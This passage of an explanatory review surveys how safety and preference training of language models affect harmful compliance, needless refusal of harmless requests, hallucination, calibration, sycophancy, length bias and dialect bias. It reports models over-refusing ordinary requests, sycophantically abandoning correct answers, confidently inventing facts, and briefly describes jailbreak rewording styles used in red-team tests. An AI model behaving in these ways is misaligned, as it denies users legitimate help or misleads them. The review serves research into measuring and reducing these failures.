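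An unsafe rate, the share of a model's answers that give harmful help, is hard to interpret without the over-refusal rate, because a model that refuses everything has an unsafe rate of zero. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five models only on refusals. One of them, ALLaM-7B, refused 19.3% of harmless prompts before this training and 99.9% after ten steps, or 320 examples. By then it also refused every harmful prompt, so it would have scored perfectly on a test made only of harmful prompts.

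### Three attempts at DPO that failed

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter assistant for Brazilian Portuguese and documents both the training that failed and the training that worked. After supervised fine-tuning on 291,223 general examples, the model refused only about 1% to 3% of harmful requests.

The model kept complying with harmful requests after each of three attempts at DPO, two on the previous version and one on the current version. The first attempt used pairs from a public dataset that contained none of the model's own answers. The second used the model's own answers, with a good refusal ranked above a harmful answer the model had given. The third used about 28,400 pairs of harmless and harmful answers from one public dataset, along with a second public dataset.

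After 153 steps in the second attempt, the model ranked almost all of the training pairs correctly, and the reward margin had reached 1.03. However, it refused none of 16 harmful requests kept out of training.

The fall in likelihood of preferred answers can't explain this, because here the refusals became more likely. With β at 0.1, their average reward of +0.85 means their log probability rose by 8.5, so a typical refusal became about 4,900 times more likely as a whole. But if the refusal was 40 tokens long and the gain was spread evenly, each token became only about 24% more likely. A model that had opened with "Sorry" 1% of the time would now do so 1.24% of the time, and would still nearly always begin by complying. Menezes and colleagues similarly explain that DPO's training figures compare two finished answers, while the model's behaviour depends largely on which token it picks first.

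Their conclusion that DPO can train perfectly and change nothing goes further than their evidence. They call the margin of 1.0 perfect, but a reward margin has no maximum, and Zephyr's was 3.80 on held-out pairs with the same β. At a margin of 1.03 the loss is still 0.31, so training could have continued well past that point, but they don't list a longer run. They also tested only 16 prompts, and 0 refusals out of 16 is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 19%. The experiment does show that a developer can't rely on the margin to tell whether a model has started refusing.

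### What worked for Manacá

Menezes and colleagues then used SFT on safety examples, following a method from the Japanese project LLM-jp. They wrote 1,539 refusals to 465 harmful requests and mixed them with helpful answers to sensitive but harmless requests and with general instructions.

The first mix for this version of the model had 200 general examples, about 11% of the total. The model refused all 16 harmful test requests but also 17 of 34 harmless ones. With 1,700 general examples, about half the mix, it refused 14 of the 16 harmful requests and 8 of the 34 harmless ones. Some of its remaining mistakes were serious, such as refusing to help a user support a friend in crisis. Menezes and colleagues raised the number of helpful examples from 145 to 280, partly by repeating those about crises. The final model refused 15 of the 16 harmful requests and 4 of the 34 harmless ones.

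When tested on more prompts, this final model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests (95% confidence interval 94.1% to 98.7%) and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones (5.8% to 14.3%). The safest of four other Portuguese models, Tucano2-qwen-1.5B, also refused 9.2% of the harmless requests but only 70.6% of the harmful ones. So a mix of about 3,500 examples, roughly 1% of the size of the general SFT data, largely closed the gap that the DPO runs had left.

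A program identified refusals by their wording and flagged six of the 218 answers as failures to refuse. Menezes and colleagues read those six by hand. Four were refusals in unexpected words and one was harmful, but they don't explain the sixth. They put the unsafe rate at 1 in 218, or 0.46%, which has an interval of about 0.1% to 2.6%. But they don't mention reading the other 212 answers, and a model can open with a refusal and then help anyway. They also don't describe testing with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals.

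To find out how much general data the mix needs, they trained six more models with the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful examples, and varied the general data from 10% to 60% of the total. The table converts their percentages to counts, and the over-refusal count at 30% is calculated from a combined score they report.

| General data in the mix | Harmful requests refused, out of 16 | Harmless requests refused, out of 34 |
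|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 11 |
| 30% | 16 | 5 |
| 40% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 15 | 4 |

Menezes and colleagues recommend 40%, but they treat the result as exploratory because they trained only one model per setting and tested each on few prompts. The apparent rise in over-refusal at 60% is a difference of two prompts, so it is less convincing than the fall from 11 refusals to 2 or 3.

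The cause of that fall is less clear. Adding general examples while keeping the number of refusals fixed increased the mix from about 2,000 examples to about 4,500 and reduced the share of refusals from 76% to 34%. The model may have benefited from the general examples themselves, the smaller share of refusals or the longer training.

### Where DPO did help

DPO has worked better on models that already refused many dangerous requests. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) applied it to the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct and the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5 Instruct. Meta and Alibaba had already used DPO to train these models.

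The team collected 2,949 dangerous requests and rewrote them in 20 jailbreak styles, such as hiding the request in Python code or asking about it in the past tense. They ran each model on the training part of this set and kept the prompts that drew unsafe answers. They then paired each unsafe answer, labeled as worse, with a safe answer from Mistral 7B or Phi 3 Small, labeled as better. This gave 2,153 to 6,410 pairs per model.

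Attack success, the share of test prompts that drew an unsafe answer, fell by what appear to be 10 to 30 percentage points. The training pairs included none of the topics or jailbreaks in the main test set, so the models had learned more than a list of forbidden prompts. Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in Qwen 7B, which kept improving as the data grew. At cloud prices, the largest training runs would have cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one.

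But over-refusal rose in the Llama models. The 70B model refused over 20% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts after training on nearly 4,000 pairs. When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues extended the data for the 8B model to 50,000 pairs, it refused up to 35% of such prompts, and 70% of a harder subset. Qwen 72B kept a stable refusal rate even with 100,000 pairs, so the number of pairs that raises over-refusal depends on the model.

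They advise developers not to mix harmless requests into the safety pairs, but in Manacá's SFT a larger share of general data was associated with much less over-refusal. The two results may be compatible, because the Llama and Qwen models had already learned from far larger datasets to answer ordinary requests, and DPO keeps a model fairly close to its starting point. Even so, the Llama results show that earlier training doesn't always prevent over-refusal.

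### Pairs from one model or several

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that taking the better answer in each pair from the strongest model available produced some of the least safe models. They gave six base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the same SFT, half of it on safety data. They then ran DPO on pairs for 10,000 safety prompts, changing only where the answers came from.

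GPT-4o scored answers to 100 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives simple averages over the six models, calculated from the published rates.

| Where the pairs came from | Average attack success | Range over the six models |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, ranked by a reward model | 14% | 1–29% |
| Answers from 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
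| The original dataset, with human labels | 26% | 4–41% |
| Answers from six small models, ranked by a reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| A larger open model's answer over the model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| The human-preferred answer over the model's own | 57% | 31–69% |

Wang and colleagues think that with the last three sources, DPO can lower its loss by favouring features of GPT-4o's style, without teaching the model anything about harm. A simple classifier could tell GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly. The training loss on those pairs did fall almost to zero within a few steps, while it fell slowly on pairs of the model's own answers.

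The researchers couldn't identify the shortcut. For one model, they tried three corrections to the pairs that ranked human-preferred answers over the model's own. Attack success started at 51%. It was 49% after they matched the lengths of the two answers, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant.

The paper doesn't report attack success rates for the models before DPO, so the table ranks the sources but doesn't show how much any of them helped. A source with a 54% attack success rate might still have improved on the SFT model. The sources performed almost equally on five general benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the differences in attack success.

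### The trade-off by stage in Arabic models

Zbib and colleagues measured refusals before and after SFT and DPO in models that can use Arabic. They used 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts written by people, and another model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. B is the share of harmless prompts that the model refused (lower is better), and H is the share of harmful prompts that it refused (higher is better).

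Subtracting H from 100 does not give the unsafe rate, because an answer can fail to refuse without giving harmful help. In an audit, human annotators found 44 answers that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt. Of these, 25 gave harmful help, 9 mixed a refusal with other content, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 steered the user towards something safe.

All the models in the "Before" column except Fanar had already been instruction-tuned, though Zbib and colleagues call them all base models. Each cell gives B, then H, in percent.

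| Model | Before | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 16.5 / 92.3 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 14.0 / 90.0 | not measured |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 22.0 / 92.8 | 31.3 / 96.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.6 / 92.4 | 13.7 / 89.5 |

The SFT data mixed refusals with helpful answers. Training on it made all five models refuse more harmful prompts, but it also more than doubled refusals of harmless prompts in Llama and the two Qwen models. ALLaM and Fanar, which their developers built mainly for Arabic, refused fewer harmless prompts than before.

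These SFT results are somewhat optimistic because Zbib and colleagues chose each model's mix using the same prompts that supply the figures in the table. They tried several mixes per model and picked the one with the lowest B among those with an H of at least 90%. When they repeated the chosen runs with different random seeds, the results were fairly stable, although Fanar's average H was just under 90%.

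DPO then used 10,000 pairs that ranked a refusal over a harmful answer and 10,000 that ranked a helpful answer over a needless refusal. Afterward, ALLaM and both Qwen models refused both harmful and harmless requests less often, while Llama refused both more often. A developer who wanted fewer needless refusals might accept the result for Qwen 7B, where H fell by 2.9 points and B by 4.9. The trade-off was poor for ALLaM, where H fell by 4.2 points and B barely changed. DPO can make a model less safe even after safety SFT.

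Many of these shifts are small compared with the errors of the model that labelled the answers. On a balanced sample, it put refusals of harmless prompts at 16.7%, while people put them at 23.3%. If the model makes the same errors before and after DPO, they largely cancel in the comparison, but nobody checked whether its errors stay the same from stage to stage.

The gains also carried over poorly to other ways of writing Arabic. The harmful requests in the training data were in Modern Standard Arabic. On a separate set of prompts in Arabizi (Arabic in Latin letters), SFT raised H in every model, but Fanar and the two Qwen models still refused fewer than 55% of harmful requests. The labelling model was also less accurate on Arabizi, so these rates are less reliable.

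### What further training undoes

People who download an open model often train it further, which can make it less safe even if their data is harmless. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, trained Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2 models on four harmless datasets. They asked the models 5,000 plainly harmful questions and used a judge model to label the answers. The table gives the unsafe rates.

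| Further training data | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Singapore culture | 4.1% | 21.7% | 4.4% |
| Python code | 4.3% | 29.8% | 3.2% |
| Science and maths | 3.7% | 46.7% | 5.6% |
| Medicine | 15.3% | 41.2% | 11.1% |
| Medicine, with reformatted answers | 4.5% | 37.7% | 6.3% |

Only the medical data clearly harmed all three models. Mistral got worse on every dataset, while the other two hardly changed on the culture, code and science data.

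Li and colleagues traced part of the damage to the format of the answers. The culture dataset, which did the least harm, used tidy Markdown with lists. When they had another model rewrite the medical answers in that format without changing their meaning, unsafe rates fell in all three models (last row). Reformatting the science and maths data the same way cut Mistral's unsafe rate from 46.7% to 12.2%, but Qwen2 became slightly less safe after training on the reformatted code.

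The culture data also contained thousands of answers in which GPT-4 had used phrases like "as an AI". Li and colleagues made versions of this dataset in the medical data's format, with and without those phrases. Llama-3's unsafe rate was 3.1% with the phrases and 39.3% without. When the data without the phrases also gave the model a role to play, the rate reached 64.2%. Neither change had much effect on Qwen2's unsafe rate. Zephyr's developers had filtered out similar phrases, which may have reduced its safety more than the missing refusals alone would suggest.

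Further training doesn't have to reduce safety this much. Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which mixing some refusals into the new training data prevented the loss.

The type of training may also matter. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 models trained with SFT on maths to others trained with RLVR on maths or code. It reports that SFT reduced safety, while RLVR preserved or improved it on five sets of harmful prompts.

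Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, based on the exact solution that DPO uses. With success as the reward, the ideal result of RLVR multiplies the probability of each possible answer by exp(success/β) before rescaling. Suppose the program rewards only correct maths and a user asks how to make a poison. A refusal and a recipe both earn zero, so each gets the multiplier exp(0) = 1 and the model refuses as often as before. More generally, they prove that the average safety of the answers to a prompt stays the same if success and safety are statistically independent.

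The ideal result assumes that training can change a model's answers to one prompt without affecting its answers to another. A real network uses the same weights to answer questions about maths and about poisons, so training on one can affect the other. This may be why refusals fell when Lu and colleagues trained a small model to find greatest common divisors.

Cho and colleagues prove a limit on how much safety can change when success and safety are related, but the limit is often too loose to be useful. If training raises the probability of one way of answering from 1% to nearly 100%, the limit is about 10, even though a safety rate can't change by more than 1.

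The SFT and RLVR models also differed in more than training method. Other teams had trained the two SFT models on different data from the RLVR runs. Three of the six RLVR models started from versions with no instruction tuning, which had little safety to lose. The results are good evidence that RLVR need not damage safety, but weaker evidence that the choice between SFT and RLVR explains the difference in safety.

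### Why the studies disagree

Differences between the starting models probably explain much of the disagreement about DPO. Manacá almost never refused, so DPO had to make refusal common. The Llama and Qwen models in the retrofitting experiments already refused some prompts and needed to learn to refuse more of them. At the other extreme, the models that Razin and colleagues trained refused so often that most of their preference pairs contained two refusals, and DPO made the models refuse less.

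The effect of size is harder to judge, because small models have often had little pretraining too. Manacá was pretrained on about 42 billion tokens. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, DPO badly weakened the refusals of a checkpoint pretrained on a similar amount, 49 billion tokens, while a checkpoint of the same size with far more pretraining kept most of its refusals. Among the models that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues retrofitted, the larger ones were safer at the start, but how much DPO helped depended more on model family than on size. Llama 8B overtook Qwen 72B in safety after only 1,000 pairs.

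The source of the pairs matters, but the experiments don't support a simple rule. Pairs of a model's own answers ranked best in Wang and colleagues' comparison but failed for Manacá. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained a model to prefer other models' safe answers over its own unsafe ones. This resembles the worst arrangements in Wang and colleagues' comparison, yet attack success fell. A model's own answers may work well only if it produces both clear refusals and clearly harmful answers for the reward model to choose between.

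The choice of test can reverse a conclusion. Wang and colleagues also counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. By that measure, attacks on one Mistral model trained on human-labelled pairs succeeded 90% of the time, but GPT-4o gave the top harm score to only 4% of the model's answers. Li and colleagues found that training on Python data left Llama-3's unsafe rate on plain harmful questions almost unchanged, at 4.3%, but doubled the rate on questions reworded as attacks, from 36.7% to 73.4%.

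## Which reliability failures remain?

A model that is good at refusing dangerous requests can still invent a date, state a guess with full confidence, drop a correct answer when the user objects, pad its replies, or judge people by their dialect. The refusal tests that developers use to check safety training would catch none of these failures. Preference tuning does not affect them all in the same way.

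### False statements

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A reliable model would have said it didn't know.

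The problem starts in pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't read, and Kalai and colleagues prove that some errors must follow. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Take a mixture that is half true statements and half random errors, and let the base model's own probabilities sort it: any statement above a fixed probability counts as true. Then

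error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ,

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out at that threshold, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is only about 0.005. If the model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it sorts nearly half the mixture wrongly, and nearly everything it writes about those birthdays must be false. A related result gives a rule of thumb. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

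None of this makes hallucination inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. But Kalai and colleagues point out that a question-and-answer database with a calculator attached never hallucinates if it says "I don't know" to everything else. Later training could in principle teach a model to abstain.

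Preference tuning doesn't necessarily stop a model from making up facts it doesn't know. Suppose a model is asked for someone's birthday, and one answer gives 3 July in a graceful sentence while another gives 15 June in a clumsy one. A judge who doesn't know the date will prefer the first, and training on the pair teaches the model to write more gracefully but doesn't teach it the birthday. If the other answer is "I don't know", the judge may still prefer the date. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference. Pairs that favour abstention are also difficult to make, because they have to match the gaps in a particular model's knowledge, and "I don't know" is the better answer only if that model doesn't know the fact.

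Benchmarks also reward guessing. Most award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way and the tenth gives only partial credit for admitting ignorance. A developer who picks checkpoints by their benchmark average will therefore tend to favor models that guess over models that abstain when unsure.

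They propose stating a confidence target in the question. With a target of 90%, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and an abstention scores 0. At 95% confidence, a model's expected score for answering is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 points, but at 80% it is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so the model should abstain.

Measurements before and after preference tuning are mixed. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested Tülu 3.1 8B, an Ai2 model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, accuracy rose from 30.6% to 45.1% on a set of maths problems but only from 60.4% to 63.8% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. The model's explanations helped raters tell its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as before, with the score for this changing by about 0.03 or less on all four benchmarks. Olmo 3 Instruct got better at recalling facts at the same stage, but the gain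 did not last through reinforcement learning.

More training doesn't reliably make models abstain. According to OpenAI's August 2025 model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models, the larger model answered 16.8% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly and 78.2% wrongly without web access. It therefore declined to answer only about 5% of them. The much smaller Portuguese model Manacá also failed to abstain, even when told to.

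Preference tuning can still reduce some false statements. Kalai and colleagues note that RLHF and DPO have reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which base models copy from their training text. Preference pairs can also rank answers by truth. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian and colleagues ran DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had more support from reference texts, or more confidence from the model itself. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way made 58% fewer factual errors in biographies than Llama-2-Chat. Pairs ranked by general helpfulness don't isolate truth in this way. The argument that grading makes hallucination persist is based on reasoning about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues did not train models under the two grading schemes to compare them.

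### Poor calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers five questions with 90% confidence and another five with 60% confidence, and gets three right in each group. Its confidence is accurate for the 60% group but 30 points too high for the 90% group.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Here that gives 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration, but a low ECE doesn't mean a model is knowledgeable. A model that guesses at random among four options and is always 25% confident would score zero.

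*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) tested base models and their released assistant versions on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with up to ten options per question.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant | ECE, base | ECE, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
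| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but calibration error rose many times over. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma assistant answered 40% of the questions correctly, and if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 93%.

Part of the reason is what each loss rewards. In pretraining and SFT, if the right continuation is "A" in 60% of similar cases, the average loss is lowest when the model gives "A" a probability of 60%. A higher probability would increase the total loss on the other 40% of cases by more than it reduces the total loss on the 60%.

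The exact solution behind DPO can turn a mild preference in the data into near-certainty in the model. Suppose that judges prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, and that the frozen copy of the model gives both the same probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward of A is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The exact solution multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.41/β). If β is 0.1, that factor is about 58, and the tuned model would choose A over B about 98% of the time. A larger β weakens the effect, and real training rarely reaches the exact solution.

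Hu and colleagues compared only the start and end of post-training, so their figures can't show how much of the damage preference tuning did. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of preference tuning by training Qwen3-4B on the same data with either SFT or DPO. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. However, the preference pairs for maths and trivia questions were unusual because the worse answer was an empty string, which teaches a model to prefer any answer to none.

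Public checkpoints suggest that models' confidence, including in false answers, can start to rise during SFT and rise further during preference tuning. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a model's first choice leads its second on multiple-choice questions. The lead grew at every stage in the OLMo 2 family. In Tülu 3, it grew during SFT and DPO, then stayed the same. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted confident false answers in Tülu 3 when answers were limited to about three tokens. SFT raised the count from 63 to 258, or from 0.28% to 1.16% of cases, before any preference tuning. DPO and RLVR then raised such counts further, by a factor of up to 13.7 in the Tülu 3 and Mistral models tested.

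Poor calibration may matter less to users than an ECE of 0.5 suggests, because they read sentences and don't see token probabilities. Developers can also recover some of the lost calibration with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This lowers the model's confidence without changing its first choice. But the correction isn't automatic, and developers need questions with known answers to fit the constant. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found notable overconfidence in the public DPO version of OLMo 2 7B and in three other preference-tuned models.

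Hu and colleagues found another repair, which is to blend the weights of the base model and the assistant. On a set of reasoning tasks, a mostly assistant blend of Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.198 for the assistant alone, and slightly better accuracy (51.0% compared with 50.7%). But toxicity rose as the base model's share of the blend grew, so this repair can improve reliability while making the model somewhat less safe.

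### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. A model that has correctly answered "eight tablets" may reply "You're right, it's twelve" when the user objects. The term also covers siding with a user's political views and excusing a user's bad behaviour.

The classic explanation for sycophancy is that the people who compare answers favour it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues analysed a public set of human preferences and found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. People and reward models also sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites another finding from that work, that some sycophantic behaviours increased when the researchers optimised Anthropic's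 Claude 2 more strongly against a reward model.

Even a slight preference for agreement among raters could have a large effect. If they chose the agreeing answer only 55% of the time, the ideal DPO solution would raise its probability from 50% to about 88%, by the same arithmetic as in the last example. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) notes that most of the evidence for such amplification is observational and doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm.

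*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments on Olmo 3 7B. The researchers took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research had proved it wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

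The preference data contained almost nothing that resembled this test. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact, none of them sycophantic. The better answers agreed with users no more often than the worse ones did (5.9% versus 6.4%, according to a judge model). When just one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the better one only 10.6% of the time.

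The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers in the preference pairs. In about half of Olmo 3's pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller Qwen model wrote the rejected one. The large model gave in to pushback 22.5 times as often as the small one. DPO makes a model more like the writer of the preferred answers and less like the writer of the rejected ones, apparently even in habits that don't appear in any single pair.

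When Blank and colleagues trained only on the pairs from those two Qwen models, the sycophancy rate rose to 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%. They also trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. SFT on the better answers alone raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did, so the contrast between the two writers matters.

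Removing 60,000 suspicious pairs from the dataset didn't lower the rate at which the model gave in to users, presumably because the signal is spread thinly over all the data. A developer could read every pair, find nothing wrong and still train a model with this problem.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three open model families at each stage of training and found that preference tuning raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The table gives the models' scores before and after the preference stage. SmolLM3 is a small open model from Hugging Face, tuned with a variant of DPO.

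| Test | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a right answer after a rebuttal | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% | 53.4% → 48.0% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% | 91.8% → 91.8% |
| Flatters or spares the user when giving advice | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% | 76.6% → 74.2% |

Most of these scores were already high after SFT. The largest later increase, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came in Olmo 3's final stage of reinforcement learning, which followed the preference stage.

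The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In tests where a user challenges a right answer, both found that DPO made Olmo 3 more sycophantic and Tülu 3 slightly less so. They disagree about the size of the increase in Olmo 3, which was 20 points in the first study and 3 in the second. That may be because the second study used maths and medical questions, with rebuttals that could include reasons and citations, and the SFT model already gave in 60% of the time. The difference between the families also fits the explanation based on which models wrote the answers. For Tülu 3, a GPT model judged answers from a large pool of models. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the large and small Qwen models, the DPO stage more than doubled Tülu 3's sycophancy rate.

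Yang, Zehr and colleagues blame SFT for sycophancy mainly because models see more SFT data than preference data. They looked for a direction in each model's internal vectors that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then measured how strongly the training data pointed toward agreement. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. Their data doesn't rule out the older explanation, preference tuning, because better answers scored higher than worse ones in all three model families. Stronger models that had already been through preference tuning also wrote much of the SFT data, so some of its sycophancy may come from another company's preference tuning.

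Results also depend on what a test counts as giving in. Yao and colleagues separate how far a claim shifts a model from how confident the model was in its answer. Suppose a user's wrong suggestion shifts the log odds by 2 in both a base model and a tuned one. The base model will change its answer if the right answer leads by only 1, while the tuned model will keep its answer if that answer leads by 5. Tuned models therefore look more resistant in a single prompt partly because they are more confident, which also makes them harder to correct when they are wrong.

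Most of the models lost that protection in conversation. When the user suggested a wrong answer before the question ("I think the answer is B"), tuned models followed it on 12% to 52% of the questions they could otherwise answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer after the model had answered, they followed it on 61% to 100%. Objecting without offering another answer ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right") seldom changed the base models' answers, except those given with low confidence, but every tuned model changed its answers more often than its base model did. Tülu 3 did so most often after SFT and less often after DPO, while OLMo 2 did so more often after each stage. These were two-turn exchanges with one-letter answers, so a model that reasons before it replies may behave differently.

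The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model involved GPT-4o, which was not lightly tuned. OpenAI released an update to the model in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, after the model started flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update had done well in standard evaluations and user trials. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

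Automated judges can introduce the same pressure without human raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* reports that when a scoring guide describes supportiveness or courtesy as validating the user and avoiding conflict, reinforcement learning can train the model to agree with the user. The claim applies only to such guides, and a guide can reward both kindness and correction.

### Length and format bias

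A comparison has length bias if the longer answer tends to win because it is longer. One reply to the painkiller question might be "Eight, spread over the day". Another might give the same number but add a heading, a bulleted list of general advice and a reminder to drink water. A judge who looks for completeness may prefer the second, although it is no more correct and the user has to search it for the number. Training on many pairs judged this way produces the overlong answers already seen in Olmo 3.

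Longer responses can account for much of the apparent improvement from preference tuning. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over SFT that a normal reward model gave. Formatting has a similar effect. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that people, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favoured features such as lists, bold text and emojis, and that a reward model could learn a strong preference for them even when biased examples made up less than 1% of its training data.

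The effect can be large on AlpacaEval, a common chat benchmark in which a judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline, a version of GPT-4. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues tested the baseline model against its own ordinary answers. Telling the model to be more detailed raised its win rate from 50% to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

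The length correction fits a statistical model that predicts the judge's choices from which model wrote the answer, how much longer that answer was than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction was. It then recalculates the win rate as if the two answers were equally long. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model wins 60% of comparisons, which is log odds of 0.41, and that length accounts for 0.31 of that in the fitted model. Without the length term, the log odds are 0.10 and the win rate is 52.5%. With this correction, the detailed version of the baseline scored 51.6% and the concise version 41.9%, and the benchmark's rankings agreed better with those from human votes.

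Length inflates many comparisons, but the gains from DPO remain after correcting for it. In *SimPO* (2024), Meng, Xia and Chen tuned Mistral 7B with DPO on UltraFeedback, much as Zephyr's developers had. The raw win rate rose from 6.2% after SFT to 12.5% after DPO, and the length-controlled rate from 8.4% to 15.1%. The correction has a drawback, since some questions need a long answer and a statistical adjustment can't always separate useful detail from padding. Neither win rate measures whether the answers are true.

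### Covert dialect bias

A model can avoid insulting a group by name and still treat its members worse. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave language models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. "He be working late" and "He is usually working late" would be one such pair. Without mentioning race, the researchers asked the models to describe the speaker, suggest a job or decide a court case.

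The models linked the African American English texts with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In one experiment, the only evidence about a defendant was a short text unrelated to the crime. On average, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% of the time when it was the standard version. In a murder case, they chose a death sentence over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for the African American English texts and 22.8% for the standard versions.

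The researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. GPT-3.5 described Black people much more favourably than GPT-3 did when the prompt mentioned them explicitly, but its prejudice about dialect was no weaker.

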